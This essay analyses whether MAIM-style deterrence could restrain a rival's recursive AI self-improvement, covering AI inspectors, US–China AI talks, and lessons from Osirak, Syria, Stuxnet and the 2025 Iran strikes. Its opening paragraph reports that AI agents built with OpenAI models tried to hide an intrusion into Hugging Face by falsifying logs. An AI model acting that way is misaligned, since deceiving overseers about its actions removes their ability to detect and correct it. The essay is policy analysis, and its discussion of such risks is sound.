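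The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could solve the espionage problem Arnold raises. A human inspector would inevitably remember useful secrets, but an AI inspector could tell the rival whether a recursion was under way without revealing how to run one. Both governments would have to trust the same AI, however. The host would worry that it might leak information, and the rival would worry that the host had tampered with it. The AI inspector would also need protection from deception by the systems it was inspecting. According to VOA, agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by falsifying logs.

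Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that can report their location, which would make undeclared sites easier to find. Inspectors could use location checks and satellite images to decide where to go, then determine on site whether the chips are running a recursion or serving customers. A state that secretly produced chips without location reporting could still evade these checks.

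Embedded evaluators may be easier to introduce, since a company can invite them without waiting for a treaty. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much such access can reveal, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's summary of redacted evidence. Choussat's proposal for auditors whom both countries accept would help, but it would require an agreement between the governments.

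### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but so far they have focused on accidents and military use rather than inspections. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in September 2026. It took place alongside trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language.

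Later that month the governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it AI. The American name does not mean that the two sides have agreed to limit superintelligence in MAIM's sense. UDN reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November.

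Ten days before that meeting, public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other. Even a reporting requirement would not have let Washington warn anyone about the Australian intrusion before OpenAI discovered it.

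Triolo expects the channel to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A recursion that went according to plan would not count as such an incident, so the channel would not normally reveal one. It could still reduce some of the danger from false alarms by giving a worried government someone to ask before it acted, though that government might not believe the answer.

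Bessent also expects the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared testing methods could make it easier for them to agree later on what counts as a dangerous ability. But the countries could exchange methods without disclosing their results, and a company running a recursion might not plan to release its models.

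Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called more generally for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and keep AI under human control.

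Trade disputes could also disrupt the dialogue, because the governments are preparing it through the same talks that cover trade. China objected to the chip restrictions issued three days before the leaders met, and Bessent said afterward that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. He expects China to keep believing it can catch up, which gives it a reason to protect its secrets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

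## What past sabotage and preventive attacks achieved

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where they had to decide on incomplete evidence whether to attack a rival's program before it produced a bomb. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". MAIM's proposers leave open how long rivals would take to notice a project and act against it, and how much their action would delay it. Nuclear history gives rough values for these.

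There are few cases to learn from. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts arguably only three attacks limited to nuclear sites: the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and its strike on a Syrian one in 2007. These cases exclude MAIM's best outcome, in which a state never starts a program because it expects an attack. They are therefore better evidence of what attacks achieve than of how often threats deter.

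### Israel's strike on Osirak

Israel easily detected Iraq's Osirak reactor because France openly agreed to sell it in 1975. Israel first tried diplomacy, then sabotage. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor's core in France, where it was awaiting shipment. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor on 7 June 1981, about six years after the sale.

According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor before a self-sustaining nuclear reaction began, because a later strike could cause a meltdown. A rival planning to stop an AI recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would have no such deadline.

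Experts disagreed widely about how soon Iraq could have had a bomb, even though the reactor's design was known. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made each year. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for a first bomb would have taken anywhere from less than eight months to five years. A government estimating how fast a secret AI project was improving itself would have much less evidence.

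Estimates of the delay also vary. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put it at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks the attack gained little or nothing, because Iraq could hardly have used the reactor to make a bomb without being noticed. French technicians worked there and filed daily reports. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used so much extra fuel that France would have noticed and cut off the supply.

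Iraq continued its nuclear effort after Osirak was destroyed. Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on a secret program. By Reiter's account, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disperse their facilities and hide heat sources from surveillance. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret program continued elsewhere.

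Scholars disagree about how much of this the attack caused. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose former co-author came to think he exaggerated. On either account, Iraq tried harder after the attack than before.

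### How long Iraq's secret program stayed hidden

In August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch warned that the strike might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). American analysts still failed to find the program. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" two years after the strike, although it noted that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy. Inspectors did not discover how far Iraq had got until after the 1991 Gulf War, about ten years after Jafar went back to work.

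The attack removed the best source of information, a known site full of foreign technicians. A successful strike on a datacenter could similarly push a developer to hide what it builds next, so a rival would know less when deciding whether to strike again.

In the 1980s, intelligence agencies missed Iraq's program to develop weapons of mass destruction. They later reported that Iraq was developing these weapons when the program no longer existed, and the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly because of this unreliable intelligence.

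### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel acted fastest against Syria, bombing its reactor in September 2007, about six months after obtaining photographs of the interior. Syria had probably begun building the reactor in the eastern desert in 2001, so detection took about six years. The photographs mattered because the building looked unremarkable from above, just as a datacenter running recursive AI self-improvement would look like any other.

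Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor. This fits a hypothesis in the Belfer Center brief that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too costly after an attack, while one that has mastered the whole process may speed up. The evidence is thin but unfavorable to MAIM, whose red line comes late in development. A developer close to full automation would already have the experts and methods it needed to start again. The brief adds that states have aimed such attacks at suspected early programs rather than at rivals close to having a weapon.

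Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by making them spin at unsafe speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Its makers apparently spent years preparing it, and most of the known damage came in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's enrichment program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the broken machines and later enriched more uranium than before.

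MIRI puts the damage at 11% of the centrifuges that the worm could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips behind a tenfold recursion, and progress depended only on the number of chips, the recursion would slow to 8.9 times the ordinary pace. It would then produce ten years' worth of progress in thirteen and a half months instead of twelve. Subtle tampering might do more harm, because the developer would no longer know which results to trust. But a saboteur that needed years to prepare would have to start long before the recursion did.

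### Iran since June 2025

Iran's enrichment program had been public knowledge since 2002. Its opponents tried sanctions, sabotage and negotiation for more than twenty years before Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025. The United States joined nine days later with strikes on Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan.

Officials immediately disagreed about how far the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program. A classified US Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, while the US director of national intelligence said Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission claimed a setback of "many years", according to NewsNation's *US strikes set Iran's nuclear program back years*. President Trump and the Israeli government had reason to present the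 attacks as a success, so the high estimates call for more caution than the low one.

A later estimate falls between them. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that American agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. After the June attacks they raised this to between nine months and a year, about six months longer. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, which suggests that Iran had come no closer to being able to build a bomb since the attacks. The attacks may therefore have gained more than six months of calendar time.

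By then the United States and Israel had been fighting Iran again since 28 February, but two months of war had left the estimate unchanged, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, was more positive about the strikes. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes the institute's finding that they had killed important personnel and badly set back Iran's ability to develop weapons. The institute's head, David Albright, told Reuters that although attackers cannot destroy knowledge, they can destroy know-how, the practical skill of making a working bomb.

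The biggest remaining problem is Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot verify where it is. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks it is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. US officials have considered sending soldiers to fetch it, which shows that an attack that leaves something important intact can lead to a more dangerous one.

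The bombing also made Iran's program harder to see. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, a Romanian news report. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports that inspectors had not seen any of the seven attacked sites since June 2025.

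Iran's leaders deny seeking a bomb, and nobody outside the country can say with confidence whether they now want one more than before. The June attacks did not resolve the attackers' concerns, and they were at war with Iran again eight months later. The New Arab reports at least 8,000 deaths in that second war. Hendrycks and Khoja chose their analogy five months before it began, and the Iranian case now looks much less like stable deterrence.

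### Two programs that nobody attacked

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely, mid-1953. American aircraft collected fallout from the test within days, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. That detection relied on fallout, and an AI company could complete a recursion without producing anything as easy to detect.

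China's nuclear program shows that early detection may not lead to an attack. American officials followed the program and expected a test. They considered attacking it and sounded out the Soviet leadership about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack because they feared a wider war and doubted that bombing would do more than delay the program. China tested a bomb the next month. Supporters of MAIM could reply that Washington thought it could live with a Chinese bomb, whereas no government could live with a rival's decisive advantage. This is a real difference, but MAIM would restrain fewer projects if governments doubted that a decisive advantage was possible.

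### What the cases imply for the response window

| Case | How long detection took | How long the response took | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | None, because the sale was public | About 6 years | Estimates from almost none to 15 years | Expanded its program in secret |
| Iraq's secret program, 1981–91 | About 10 years | No attack before the 1991 war | None before the war | Continued until the war |
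| Syria, 2007 | About 6 years | About 6 months | Apparently permanent | Did not rebuild |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Site public since 2002 | About 7 years | Estimates from almost none to 2 years | Replaced the centrifuges and expanded |
| Iran, June 2025 | Program public since 2002 | More than 20 years | About 6 months added to the time needed for a bomb | Kept inspectors out of the attacked sites |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Test detected within days, but expected about 4 years later | No attack | None | Built the bomb |
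| China, 1964 | Known before the test | Attack considered, then rejected | None | Built the bomb |

Israel's response against Syria took six months, the shortest in the table. The response window in the earlier example of a tenfold recursion was seven months, so a rival that needed six months to decide and attack would have one month to recognize the recursion.

Governments can move faster when they have to. In 1962 the Kennedy administration settled on a blockade within a week of learning about Soviet missiles in Cuba. But its photographs left little doubt about what the missiles were. A government that suspected a recursion would probably take longer to establish the facts than to choose a response.

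The delays look more useful for MAIM. A six-month delay did not end Iran's program, but it would cancel most or all of the four-to-nine-month lead that tests have found between American and Chinese models. Like any short halt, it would mainly help a rival that planned its own recursion.

### Attacks on datacenters

Until 2026, analysts mostly had to infer how vulnerable datacenters were to military attack. On 1 March of that year, drones damaged three Amazon datacenters, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on a very large scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's sites.

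Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones that can back each other up if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans failed as a result. The outage disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. Further strikes followed, the last reported in early April, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

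These attacks support MAIM's claim that datacenters are easy to damage, since drones disabled large parts of them for months. But Amazon could advise its customers to move to other regions, and an AI developer with spare capacity elsewhere could do the same. Suppose a developer without spare capacity ran its tenfold recursion on three equal sites, and an attack disabled two of them for four months. If its speed fell in proportion, it would still make about 13 months of progress at the ordinary pace in that time, and its lead over a rival working at that pace would keep growing.

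The attacks are weaker evidence about escalation. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes in a war that had already begun, and it hit American-owned buildings in smaller countries. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran also threatened datacenters across the region. The United States and Iran agreed to a truce on 7 April, so the strikes did not prevent one. These events do not show how the United States would respond if China bombed a datacenter in Texas during peacetime.

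### A false alarm about a Chinese ship

In the same war, a false report nearly led one nuclear power to use force against another. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the AI had misidentified the cargo, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

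The account relies on anonymous sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Still, it gives an example of the false alarms that make rare threats hard to detect. The Americans would have seen their mistake if they had boarded the ship, but a government that hacked a datacenter might never learn that no recursion had been running there.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

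Nuclear programs moved slowly enough that rivals could detect them late and still stop them. Israel took six years to find the Syrian reactor and could still destroy it before it was finished. The tenfold recursion in the earlier example would take only a year. Rivals should notice many AI projects sooner, because AI developers publish far more about their work than Syria did, but they would have a much smaller margin for error.

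A developer could also keep copies of its best model in several countries, so an attacker would have to concentrate on the chips that run it. The nearest nuclear equivalent is Iran's enriched uranium, which preserves years of work even after the centrifuges are gone, but uranium is heavy and radioactive, and Iran cannot duplicate it.

Chips may be easier to withhold than nuclear equipment was. France declined to rebuild Osirak, and Reiter thinks French control over the reactor's fuel would have stopped Iraq without bombing. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so their refusal to replace damaged ones could turn a short interruption into a long one. The United States has much more influence over those companies than China does. China's most direct way to cut off American supplies would be to move against Taiwan, which would risk a major war.

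The most important difference between these attacks and sabotage under MAIM is the target's power to retaliate. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their opponents attacked. Even a strong conventional army has made the United States cautious. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck's warning that after a strike like Osirak against North Korea, "they will be coming south." North Korea later built a bomb. The American attacks on Iran therefore show what a superpower will do to a much weaker state, but MAIM requires China to be willing to attack the United States.
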